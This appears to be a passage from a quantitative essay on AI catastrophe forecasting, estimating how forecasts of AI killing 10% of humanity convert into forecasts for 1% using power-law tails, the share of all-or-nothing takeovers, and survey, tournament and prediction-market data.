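Suppose 100 AI catastrophes each kill at least 10% of people and half of them are all-or-nothing, so w is 0.5. The process that produces those 50 adds none that kill between 1% and 10%, so it contributes only 50 catastrophes that kill at least 1%. The other 50 follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53, which gives 3.4 times as many events above 1% as above 10%, or about 169. The total above 1% is 50 + 169 = 219, so m is 219/100, or about 2.2.

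For any w and α,

m = w + (1 − w) × 10^α

| All-or-nothing share (w) | m if α = 0.5 | m if α = 0.7 | m if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two exponents cover most of the fits to wars and epidemics, and the third matches Steinhardt's list of historical catastrophes. Applying the factors in the table to the 2% forecast gives estimates from 2% to 18%.

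Even a strong belief in all-or-nothing outcomes doesn't always bring m close to 1. With w at 0.9 and α at 1, only a tenth of the 10% catastrophes follow the power law, but the power law adds enough smaller catastrophes to make m 1.9.

The formula assumes that when the all-or-nothing process fails, it kills less than 1% of people. Failed takeovers might kill more than that, and a successful takeover might kill only a few percent. Someone who expects this can multiply the first w by a factor for takeovers. Greenblatt's estimates allowed a factor of up to 2.2 for successful ones, which would raise m in the example from 2.2 to

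0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × 3.4 = 2.8

### Estimating w from a forecast about 95%

Forecasting w directly is hard because w describes the process behind a catastrophe, not the death toll. People do forecast something close to it, the chance t that a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people will kill at least 95%.

It would be a mistake to use t as w, because a power law also produces some near-total catastrophes. The toll has to be 9.5 times higher to get from 10% to 95%, so the share of power-law events that get there is

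9.5^(−0.53) = 30%

if tolls above 100% count as everyone dying. All of the all-or-nothing events get there too, so

t = w + (1 − w) × 9.5^(−α)

and solving for w gives

w = (t − 9.5^(−α)) / (1 − 9.5^(−α))

If t is 50% and α is 0.53, then w = (0.50 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.29, and m is 2.7. Using 50% for w instead would give an m of 2.2.

The weak point is the 30%, which falls to 17% with Cirillo and Taleb's transformation and to 1% if we truncate the curve at 100%. These choices change w a lot but hardly change m.

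| t | w if the excess counts as everyone dying | w with the transformation | w if truncated at 100% | m across the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 3.1 to 3.4 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| 68% | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 2.0 to 2.1 |

The reason is that only the catastrophes below 95% say anything about how many there are below 10%. They make up a fraction 1 − t of the 10% catastrophes, and nearly all of them must come from the power law. As on a truncated power law, events between 1% and 10% are 10^α times as common as these. So, ignoring the small gap between 95% and 100%,

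m ≈ 1 + (1 − t) × 10^α

With t at 50%, this gives 1 + 0.5 × 3.4 = 2.7, the same answer as before, without any estimate of w.

A reader who has a forecast of t therefore doesn't need to decide whether the severity curve has a second peak. The exponent α is still a problem because m depends on it. For example, if t is 50% and α is 1 instead of 0.53, m is 6.

### What Metaculus users expect

The AI question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) matches t almost exactly: if an AI catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the human population by 95% or more within 25 years? The latest available forecast is 30%, from 309 forecasters.

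The Metaculus forecast used to be much higher. In October 2024, when 226 people had answered, the median was 68% and the mean was 60%. The median was 57% somewhat later, with 230 forecasters, and 50% in early 2025. It isn't clear how much of the fall came from people changing their minds and how much from new people joining.

| Metaculus forecast of t | m, with α = 0.53 | Chance of a 1% catastrophe by 2050, from the experts' 2% |
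|---|---|---|
| 68% (October 2024) | 2.1 | 4.2% |
| 50% (early 2025) | 2.7 | 5.3% |
| 30% (latest) | 3.4 | 6.6% |

A lower t raises the estimate for 1% because the calculation holds the 10% forecast fixed. If fewer of the catastrophes in that forecast are near-total, more must be partial, and a higher chance of partial catastrophes implies a higher chance of smaller ones.

In practice, the forecast for a catastrophe that kills 10% of people may fall at the same time. Metaculus users' estimate of the chance that a global catastrophe would be due to AI fell from 40% in early 2025 to 25% by June 2026. If the chance of a catastrophe from any cause is still 33%, multiplying the two forecasts now gives about 8%, down from 13%.

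The forecasts behind these medians vary widely. In early 2025, the middle half of the forecasts of t ran from 15% to 87.5%, so m ranges from 3.9 down to 1.4. Yudkowsky commented on Manifold that AI kills everyone in most such cases. He was discussing a 5% threshold, but his view would put t above 50% and m below 2.7.

Forecasters who care about points also have a reason to answer too low. The question closes at the end of 2099, so few of the people answering it will ever see their score, and anyone who correctly predicts a near-total catastrophe will probably not be alive to receive the points.

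The same series has questions about other causes, which help show whether 30% is high. For biological catastrophes, the forecast is 7%, from 166 forecasters. It has changed little from earlier values of 8% in autumn 2024 and 9% when there were 147 forecasters. For nuclear catastrophes, Metaculus shows 5%.

These numbers are far below the 30% that the power law gives when the excess counts as everyone dying. Putting 7% into the formula for w gives −0.33, but a share can't be negative. The negative value means that forecasters expect the curve for pandemics to bend down well before 95%. The formula that uses t directly still works and gives a factor of 4.2 for biological catastrophes.

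The 7% also offers another way to estimate w for AI. Suppose that partial AI catastrophes would kill 95% of people as rarely as Metaculus users expect pandemics to. Then the all-or-nothing share is

(0.30 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07) = 0.25

So w could be zero or about a quarter, depending on which smooth curve we compare AI with. Metaculus users clearly think that AI catastrophes are more likely than pandemics to kill nearly everyone. The value of m is about 3.4 whether this belief gives the curve a second peak or only makes it flatter.

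### What the XPT's extinction forecasts add

The XPT also asked its participants about extinction. Hadshar gives the medians for extinction by AI by 2100 as 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Dividing these by the same groups' forecasts of a 10% catastrophe gives

superforecasters: 0.38 / 2.13 = 18%

AI experts: 3 / 12 = 25%

These look like forecasts of t, and they are lower than any of the Metaculus values above. They are also below the 30% that a power law can produce by itself, so they give little support for a second peak. Cirillo and Taleb's transformation is more favorable to a second peak, because under it only about 7% of 10% catastrophes would end in extinction as the XPT defines it. Even then, w is only 0.11 for the superforecasters and 0.19 for the experts.

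The XPT counted extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. If 95% of today's population died, 415 million people would survive, 83,000 times that threshold. A forecaster who expected AI to kill 99% of people whenever it killed at least 10% would therefore give an extinction ratio near zero, even though their distribution of deaths would have a very large second peak at 99%.

The participants had reasons to treat killing the last few thousand people as a separate problem. Some argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) similarly argues that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war, and that even the worst pandemic might not reach an uncontacted tribe in the Amazon. Alexander suggests that participants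 gave AI the highest risk of extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

The comparison with other causes supports this. The superforecasters' probability of extinction by 2100 is 1.9% of their probability of catastrophe for nuclear weapons, 0.7% for pathogens, and 18% for AI. The AI ratio is about ten times the nuclear ratio.

An extinction would also kill more than 95% of people, so the XPT ratios are best read as lower limits on t. If α is 0.53, m is then at most about 3.8 for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. These limits are rough because each ratio is one median divided by another.

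The ratios also rise with later dates. The superforecasters' ratio is 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100, and the experts' is 6%, 22% and 25%. Both groups seem to think that an earlier AI catastrophe would be less likely to cause human extinction, which makes sense if AI becomes more capable over time. For a calculation that runs to 2050, m can be as high as 4.3 using the superforecasters' 4%.

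### Rescaling before averaging

Suppose two people each give a 5% chance of a 10% catastrophe. One expects only near-total catastrophes, with a factor of 1, and the other expects only partial ones that follow the curve for wars, with a factor of 3.4. Their forecasts for a 1% catastrophe are 5% and 16%, which average 10.5%.

Averaging first does no harm here because the two people gave the same forecast for the 10% risk. The average forecast is 5% and the average factor is 2.2, which together give 10.6%. The order matters much more if they also disagree about the 10% risk.

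| Near-total believer: 10% toll | Partial believer: 10% toll | Near-total believer: 1% toll | Partial believer: 1% toll | Average for 1% | Result of averaging first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 16% | 10.5% | 10.6% |
| 9% | 1% | 9% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| 1% | 9% | 1% | 27% | 14% | 10.6% |

In every row, the average forecast for a 10% catastrophe is 5%. The correct average for a 1% catastrophe ranges from 6.2% to 14%, because a different person accounts for most of the 5% in the last two rows.

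The row with 9% and 1% is probably the most realistic. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of debate in 2023, the median worried participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe. The skeptics' medians were 1% and 0.12%.

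An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The worried group thought an existential catastrophe was 63% as likely as a catastrophe that killed 60% of people (20% / 32%), and the skeptics thought it was 12% as likely (0.12% / 1%).

Both ratios are rough substitutes for t. Starting from 60% dead instead of 10% makes them too high, while requiring an existential catastrophe instead of 95% dead makes them too low. They give a factor of 2.3 for the worried group and 4.0 for the skeptics, so the people with the highest forecasts seem to need the lowest factors. Averaging forecasts and factors separately would therefore overstate the chance of a 1% catastrophe.

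Metaculus users show some of the same division. The 44 forecasts on Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. If half of them were 1% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 37%. The mean mostly reflects the people who consider extinction likely, whose high forecasts don't show in the median.

Medians are also harder to convert because the median forecaster may change with the threshold. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of people at 1%, 2% and 10%, and only the first expects partial catastrophes. Their forecasts for a catastrophe that kills 1% of people are then 3.3%, 2% and 10%. The median rises from 2% to 3.3%, a factor of 1.7, although each person's own factor is either 1 or 3.4.

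The best solution is to rescale each forecast separately and then take the median or average. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it estimated AI's share of total catastrophic risk. It calculated the share implied by each respondent's forecasts, then took the median. The institute could estimate m the same way by asking each panelist about both 1% and 10%, or both 10% and 95%.

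The same rule applies to one person who has several kinds of catastrophe in mind, except that the risks from different pathways add up instead of being averaged. Suppose half of the 2% comes from takeovers with a factor of 1.3 and half from pandemics with a factor of 4. The combined factor is

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.65

and the chance of a 1% catastrophe is 5.2%. The weights have to be shares of the catastrophes that kill at least 10%. In this example, pandemics cause half of those catastrophes but about three-quarters of the ones that kill at least 1% (2 / 2.65). Someone who thinks about AI catastrophes in general, most of which would be on the smaller side, could easily put three-quarters into the formula as the weight on pandemics. That would raise m to 3.3 by counting the smaller pandemics twice.

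## Checking the factor against forecasts made at several death tolls

No published survey seems to have asked the same people for the chance that AI kills at least 1% of humanity and the chance that it kills at least 10%. The closest substitute is the XPT, whose participants forecast both tolls for pandemics. Their answers give factors from 3.4 to 9.6, which match or exceed those from the historical curves.

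The available forecasts about AI itself cover death tolls that are much further apart, and most of them give factors below 3. Some of the difference may be real, since many people expect AI catastrophes to be all-or-nothing. But some of it probably comes from how people answer questions about very unlikely events.

### Pandemics that kill 1% and 10%

Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the median forecasts for engineered and natural pathogens. Both tolls count deaths within a five-year period before 2100.

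| Forecasters and type of pathogen | More than 1% die | At least 10% die | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, engineered | 4% | 0.8% | 5.0 |
| Biorisk experts, engineered | 10.25% | 3% | 3.4 |
| Superforecasters, natural | 3.63% | 1% | 3.6 |
| Biorisk experts, natural | 8.14% | 0.85% | 9.6 |

Converting to hazards first would raise these factors by less than 0.4. Three of the four are between 3 and 5, like most factors from fitted curves.

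The two columns come from separate surveys, so a participant may never have compared the two answers. The 1% question was part of the main tournament. The organizers feared that discussion could produce dangerous information about the deadliest pathogens, so they asked about 10% only in short surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion.

Only seven biorisk experts and 73 superforecasters completed the final survey, so the experts' median is one person's answer. If that person had given 2% for natural pathogens instead of 0.85%, the factor would have been 4.1 instead of 9.6. Combining the two types of pathogen reduces this noise somewhat and gives factors of 4.2 for superforecasters and 4.8 for experts.

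These factors are also ratios of two medians, so, as explained earlier, they could be higher or lower than the factor most of the forecasters believe in.

The forecasts for natural pathogens show how people adjust historical rates. Most teams took the historical rate of pandemics that kill more than 1% of people to be between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, and several noted that this implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The median forecasts are far lower, mainly because forecasters expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to help. But the superforecasters' factor of 3.6 is close to the 4.1 from Cirillo and Taleb's epidemics, so they seem to have lowered the chances by roughly the same proportion at every death toll. The experts' factor of 9.6 would make sense if modern medicine is especially good at stopping the largest pandemics, but there were only seven experts, so it could easily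 be chance.

The experts' answers on engineered pathogens help test how much a second peak matters. They gave a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen and a 3% chance of a 10% catastrophe. That ratio of one third is higher than either XPT group's ratio for AI, yet the experts' factor is still 3.4. If a third of the 10% catastrophes are near-total, the rest must have a tail exponent of about 0.56 to produce that factor under the mixture formula, which is close to the exponent for wars between states. The factor can therefore stay above 1 even when the chance of extinction is substantial.

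XPT participants also forecast how many bioweapon attacks would happen by 2050. Superforecasters expected two that kill more than 1,000 people and 0.19 that kill more than 100,000. The expected number falls by a factor of 10.6 as the death toll rises by two tenfold steps, or 3.3 per step. The experts expected 3.4 of the smaller attacks, but their median for the larger ones was zero, which makes the factor infinite. Perhaps some of them gave the most likely number instead of the average. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their forecasts for particular pathways with those for the total risk.

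### From 50 deaths to 10% of humanity

LEAP's ninth survey includes AI forecasts at two levels of severity. Experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 2% chance of a 10% catastrophe. For the smaller event, the Forecasting Research Institute also reports medians of 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

To estimate the curve between them, draw a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is the same as assuming a power law:

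Hazard at 50 deaths: −ln(0.38) = 0.968

Hazard at 10% of humanity: −ln(0.98) = 0.0202

Number of tenfold steps from 50 to 830 million: log₁₀(830,000,000 / 50) = 7.22

m = (0.968 / 0.0202)^(1/7.22) = 48^(1/7.22) = 1.7

The experts' 2% would then become 3.4% for a 1% catastrophe, about half of the 6.6% from the wars between states.

A straight line may be the wrong shape. On a lognormal curve, for example, the factor increases with the toll. A simple way to allow for this is to assume the curve is flat at 50 deaths and steepens at a constant rate from there. The last tenfold step, from 1% to 10% of people, then accounts for 26% of the total drop on the logarithmic scale, compared with 14% for a straight line, and m is 48^0.26, or 2.7.

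| Forecasters and scenario | 10% toll by 2050 | m, straight line | m, steepening curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, rapid progress | 5% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Experts, no assumption | 2% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Experts, slow progress | 1% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.88% | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The rows for rapid and slow progress both use 62% for the smaller event, although faster progress would presumably make that event more likely too. Using one figure for both makes the factor slightly too low for rapid progress and slightly too high for slow progress.

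The curve could also fall steeply at first and then flatten, if small AI disasters are mostly accidents and the largest ones are mostly takeovers. If an expert gives 4% for a million deaths and 2% for 830 million, a straight line between those two points gives a factor of only 1.3. So 1.7 is too low if the curve steepens and too high if it flattens, and the two LEAP forecasts aren't enough to tell which it does.

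The damage clause makes the factor too high. A cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody counts toward the 62%, so the chance of an AI event with 50 deaths must be lower, and the true line is flatter. Spreading the error over the line's seven steps reduces its effect on m. If half of the hazard at the lower end comes from events that qualify only through damage, m falls from 1.7 to 1.6, and if nine-tenths does, it falls to 1.2.

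The two forecasts rule out the view that AI disasters follow the curve for wars at every death toll. On that view, starting from the experts' 2% and multiplying by 3.4 at each step down to 50 deaths gives about 136 AI disasters by 2050, or more than five a year. Someone who expected that many would put the chance of at least one close to 100%. If m is 3.4 between 1% and 10%, the average factor below 1% can't be more than about 1.5.

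Anyone who uses the LEAP forecasts with a factor of 3.4 has to believe that AI disasters with 50 deaths are only about 14 times as common as those with 83 million. That isn't impossible, since the power law for wars between states holds only above 7,061 deaths, and lognormal curves are flatter at small tolls. But if that ratio seems far too low, either the 62% is too low or the factor of 3.4 is too high for the experts' 2%.

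### A survey with three death tolls

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks estimated the chance that various dangers would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median estimates. A billion is about 12% of today's population. The last column below shows the average factor per tenfold step, over the three steps from a million to a billion.

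| Danger | 1 million dead | 1 billion dead | Extinction | Factor per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1.3 |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1.5 |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 1.5 |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 2.2 |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 2.6 |

For AI, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same, as the all-or-nothing view predicts. The medians also limit m, whatever the shape of the curve. The chance of 83 million deaths is at most the 10% for a million, and the chance of 830 million is at least the 5% for a billion, so m is at most 2.1.

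This was an informal survey of people who had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom left out people who didn't answer a question, some of whom may have meant zero, and they warn that cognitive biases probably affected the results. All the medians for AI are round numbers. If people who wrote 10% meant anything from 8% to 12%, and people who wrote 5% meant anything from 4% to 7%, the limit on m could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.1.

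The row for natural pandemics suggests a more systematic problem. In 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety counted four pandemics in the previous 100 years that killed more than a million people in a year. The 100 years before 2008 also had four, with the 1918 influenza in place of COVID-19. At that rate, we would expect 3.7 more between 2008 and 2100, so the chance of at least one would be about 97%, much higher than the median of 60%.

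Replacing the 60% with the historical rate, while keeping the 5% for a billion deaths, raises the factor for natural pandemics from 2.6 to 4.2, which agrees with the fitted curves. The participants may have expected medicine to prevent many of the smaller pandemics, or they may have underestimated how common those are. If they made the same mistake about AI, its factor of 1.3 is also too low, but there is no historical rate for AI to check this against.

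Samotsvety forecast a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a single year during the following ten. Comparing this with the experts' interpolated 0.7% chance of a 10% catastrophe by 2035 gives a factor of 2.5 per tenfold increase in deaths. One of the forecasters instead cited Metaculus values that imply about a 2.5% chance of a 10% catastrophe by 2035, which would make the factor 1.6.

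Each comparison combines forecasts from different groups of people, so the factor partly reflects disagreement between the groups. The six Samotsvety forecasts ranged from 1% to 40%. The forecaster who gave 40% put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths at 70% with superintelligence and 20% without it. This forecaster also counted deaths from wars fought with AI. LEAP's question covered only catastrophes that AI causes directly, so its experts may have left out most such wars.

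### Epidemics that people cause with AI's help

Another way to check m is to estimate q, the chance that the worst AI event kills between 1% and 10% of people, for one pathway at a time. For pandemics, a starting point is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3%, or 1.5% if large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) gained several abilities.

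One of those abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent didn't expect this until after 2030, but when the researchers later ran the comparison, existing models could already do it.

On these numbers, AI adds 1.2 percentage points a year. Over 25 years, that comes to 0.30 extra epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths. Getting from 100,000 to 83 million takes 2.92 tenfold steps. With the tail exponent of 0.62 from Cirillo and Taleb's epidemics, the expected number falls by a factor of

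10^(0.62 × 2.92) = 65

so the chance that AI leads to an epidemic that kills 1% of humanity by 2050 is about 0.5%. The chance of one that kills 10% is about 0.1%, and q from this pathway is roughly 0.35 percentage points. If the experts' 2% is right and there were no other partial catastrophes, m would be 1.2. A factor of 3.4 needs a q of 4.6 points, more than ten times as much.

But the XPT forecasts imply that, for engineered pathogens, the probability falls much more slowly as the death toll rises. At the baseline rate of 0.3% a year, we would expect 0.23 human-caused epidemics with 100,000 deaths between 2022 and 2100. The XPT superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill 1% of people in that period. These estimates differ by a factor of 5.7, not 65.

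Applying the factor of 5.7 to the 0.30 extra epidemics gives a 5.1% chance of one that kills 83 million people by 2050. With the superforecasters' factor of 5 for the last step, q is about 4 percentage points and m is about 3, even if no other kind of AI event kills between 1% and 10% of people. So the answer depends almost entirely on whether engineered pandemics would become rarer with size as quickly as natural ones have.

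Assuming safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, the experts lowered their forecast from 1.5% to 0.4% a year. The baseline is 0.3%, so these measures would cut AI's contribution from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.1. If they did little to prevent takeovers, they would lower m as well as the overall risk, because they would mostly prevent partial catastrophes.

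### Prices on Manifold

The pair of AI forecasts closest to 1% and 10% comes from the betting site Manifold. *Manifold's Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* belongs to a series of markets that differ only in the death toll. In principle, the price of each market is its traders' estimate of the probability. These were the prices in April 2025, with the factor between each toll and the one ten times higher:

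| Deaths from an AI disaster before 2040 | Price | Factor to the next toll |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 36% | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 29% | 1.2 |
| 1 million | 25% | 1.4 |
| 10 million | 18% | 1.1 |
| 100 million | 16% | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 7% | |

The step from 100 million deaths to a billion, or from 1.2% of humanity to 12%, gives an m of 2.4. The average over all seven steps is 1.5. As with the LEAP forecasts, m depends on whether we use one step or the whole curve.

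The prices are weak evidence. Only nine people had traded in the market for 10 million deaths. Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Even if that held for these markets, the true probabilities behind the prices of 16% and 7% could be 12% and 11%, which give a factor of 1.1, or 20% and 3%, which give 7.3.

In a similar series that ran to 2029, Manifold's prices in early 2025 were 55% for at least 1,000 deaths and 56% for at least 10,000. The second probability can't be higher than the first. Nobody had taken advantage of this, although a trader could have bet on the first and against the second for a total of 99 cents per dollar of payout, with at least one of the two bets certain to win.

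The site's markets are also inconsistent with each other. In Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*, eight traders put the chance by 2040 at 15%, compared with 25% in the series above. Some of the gap comes from the rogue AI market's narrower definition, which excludes disasters whose risks the operators knew about and ignored, whereas the series counts AI behavior that is merely reckless. But the rogue AI market also adds up separate incidents within a year, which should make its price higher.

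Neither market includes most wars. The series excludes deaths caused by an AI that correctly follows an authorized human's orders, and its creator hadn't decided whether a pandemic from an AI-designed bioweapon would count. The factor from the series therefore applies mostly to accidents and takeovers.

Traders also can't collect their winnings if everyone is dead. Someone who expects extinction has no financial reason to bet on any of these tolls, so the prices may leave out extinction altogether. The same omission matters more at a billion deaths than at 100 million because the price there is lower. Suppose the true chance of extinction by 2040 is 5% and the prices include none of it. Adding its hazard to both tolls gives

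m = (0.174 + 0.051) / (0.073 + 0.051) = 1.8

instead of 2.4. With a 10% chance of extinction, m would be 1.6.

Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem with a market on extinction by 2030 that returns everyone's original stakes before the outcome is known. Until then, traders can profit from changes in the price. In early 2025 its price was 13%, while the price in an ordinary market on nearly the same question was 5%. One would expect this difference if traders in ordinary markets ignore extinction. But people who share Yudkowsky's views may also be more likely to find and trade in his market.

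### Why the 2026 Delphi study doesn't supply a point

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study of 24 AI risks that Axios reported on, has a threshold of a million deaths, so it looks like another point for the curve. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The 272 experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, the highest of which was "catastrophic".

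If we treat the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities as the chance of a million deaths over five years and compare it with the LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030, we get a factor of 4.5 for each tenfold increase in deaths. This fits the historical curves, but the match is a coincidence and isn't evidence for the factor.

An outcome can also count as catastrophic because of intangible harm or a loss above $100 billion. LEAP's question pairs the same $100 billion with 50 deaths, which is 20,000 times fewer than one million. If an expert was thinking mainly about money, we can learn almost nothing about deaths from their probability.

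Saeri and colleagues note that the different harms may not be equally severe. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths, not 1 million, and that small changes to these definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. The figures are also panel averages, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the LEAP figures are medians.

Even with practical safeguards, five risks still had a catastrophic probability above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality and unemployment. These two would presumably do most of their damage without killing a million people in a single event. All 24 risks stayed above 5%. That could happen just because an expert who is unsure how to divide 100% among five levels may well put a few percent in each.

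### Whether people's probabilities respond to the death toll

All these factors assume that people lower their probabilities enough as the death toll rises. There is good reason to doubt this, especially for the general public. Rethink Priorities (2024) found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. In LEAP, the public's median estimate was 35% for an AI event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

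Taken literally, these two medians imply a factor of 1.1 for each tenfold increase in deaths, from 50 people to all of humanity. The dates and respondents differ, but it is hard to believe that anyone who had thought about both questions would consider extinction nearly half as likely as an accident that kills 50 people.

Experts can make similar mistakes when different people answer each question. In one survey of AI researchers, the median chance of extinction from AI was 5%. Another group of respondents was asked only about extinction caused by humans failing to control AI. Their median was 10%, even though this is just one way AI could cause extinction. This may have happened because the middle answers were split between 5% and 10%, so a few people could move the median from one to the other. But the factor m depends on this kind of comparison, so a twofold error could turn a true factor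 of 2 into 1.

The answer format matters even more. In the XPT organizers' survey of college graduates, asking for answers as "1 in X" instead of as percentages cut the median for human extinction from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The examples of rare events that came with the "1 in X" format probably lowered the answers, while a percentage scale encourages people to choose whole numbers.

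The ratio between the two medians hardly changed, though. AI accounted for 40% of the extinction risk in the percentage format and 50% in the other format, even though both probabilities were more than half a million times lower in the latter. If answers about different death tolls behave the same way, m may be much more reliable than p10 or p1. The XPT result compares causes of extinction, not death tolls, so it is only an encouraging sign.

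Rounding to whole percentages can distort m when the probabilities are small. Someone who believes the chance is 0.2% for the larger toll and 1% for the smaller one has a factor of 5, but if they round 0.2% up to 1%, the factor becomes 1. Superforecasters probably round up this way less than other people, which may be one reason their LEAP forecasts give higher factors than the experts'.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people rounded less in surveys about health when they marked their answer on a line from 0% to 100% instead of writing a number, giving fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. The effect was strongest among people who were less comfortable with numbers. But such a line leaves hardly any room to distinguish 0.2% from 1%.

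The "1 in X" format can also confuse respondents. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis (2023)*, some people think "1 in 700" is more likely than "1 in 500" because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who makes that mistake could give the larger death toll the higher probability. A survey can avoid this by using a fixed denominator, for example by asking in how many of 10,000 possible futures AI kills at least 1% of people, and in how many of the same 10,000 it kills at least 10%.

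Even with better formats, forecasters would still lack feedback. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because accuracy feedback comes so slowly. In the journal article on the XPT, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. That would make sense if people become less careful when nobody can soon prove them wrong.

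LEAP's forecast for 50 deaths may prove right or wrong in the 2030s, but its forecast of 2% for a 10% catastrophe may never be tested. If people give too high a number for the larger toll because of this, the line between LEAP's two points is too flat and its factor of 1.7 is too low. Correcting the mistake would lower p10 and raise m. For example, if the right figure for a 10% catastrophe were 0.5% instead of 2%, the straight line would give a factor of 2.1, and the chance of a 1% catastrophe would be about 1% instead of 3.4%.

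## A full worked estimate and what changes it most

The LEAP experts' forecasts imply about a 0.9% chance that AI kills at least 1% of people by the end of 2030, and about a 2.3% chance by the end of 2035. Reasonable changes to the inputs give a range of 0.2% to 4% for 2030 and 0.7% to 7% for 2035. The pace of AI progress affects the 2030 estimate more than the rescaling factor does, but the two affect the 2050 estimate about equally.

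### The calculation, line by line

**1. The estimate starts with the forecasts for a catastrophe that kills 10% of people.** The experts gave a 0.08% chance by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 if it is rapid.

**2. Interpolate to 2035.** A quarter of the hazard for 2031 to 2050 falls in the first five years.

Slow: 0.00080 + 0.25 × (0.01005 − 0.00080) = 0.0031, or 0.31%

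Rapid: 2.0%, by the same calculation

**3. Moderate progress.** LEAP published no forecast for this scenario, so this estimate uses the geometric mean of the forecasts for slow and rapid progress. This assumes that risk rises by the same factor from slow to moderate progress as from moderate to rapid.

2030: √(0.08% × 1%) = 0.28%

2035: √(0.31% × 2.0%) = 0.79%

**4. Weighting the scenarios.** LEAP's own 23% for rapid progress is a forecast of how panelists will vote, so it's better to take the weights from another survey. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) described nearly the same three scenarios and asked each person for their own probability of each. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title, the average economist gave 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress, which leaves 39% for slow progress.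 Wladawsky-Berger (2026) puts slow progress at 38% for AI experts and 45% for superforecasters.

2030: 0.39 × 0.08% + 0.47 × 0.28% + 0.14 × 1% = 0.30%

2035: 0.39 × 0.31% + 0.47 × 0.79% + 0.14 × 2.0% = 0.77%

**5. Choose α and w.** A tail exponent of 0.6 is near the middle of the fits to wars and epidemics. For the all-or-nothing share, one third is a little above the zero to one quarter that Metaculus forecasts suggest, because LEAP's phrase "directly caused by AI" probably made its experts think more about takeovers. Both are judgments. The mixture formula then gives

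m = 0.33 + 0.67 × 10^0.6 = 0.33 + 0.67 × 3.98 = 3.0

**6. Apply the factor through hazards.**

2030: 1 − (1 − 0.0030)^3.0 = 0.90%

2035: 1 − (1 − 0.0077)^3.0 = 2.3%

Step 3 is the least certain part of the starting forecast, but it can be checked against the forecasts the experts made without assuming anything about progress. Those were 0.3% by 2030 and, after interpolation, 0.73% by 2035, very close to the weighted figures. The same weights give 2.1% by 2050 and 4.3% by 2100, compared with the panel's 2% and 5%.

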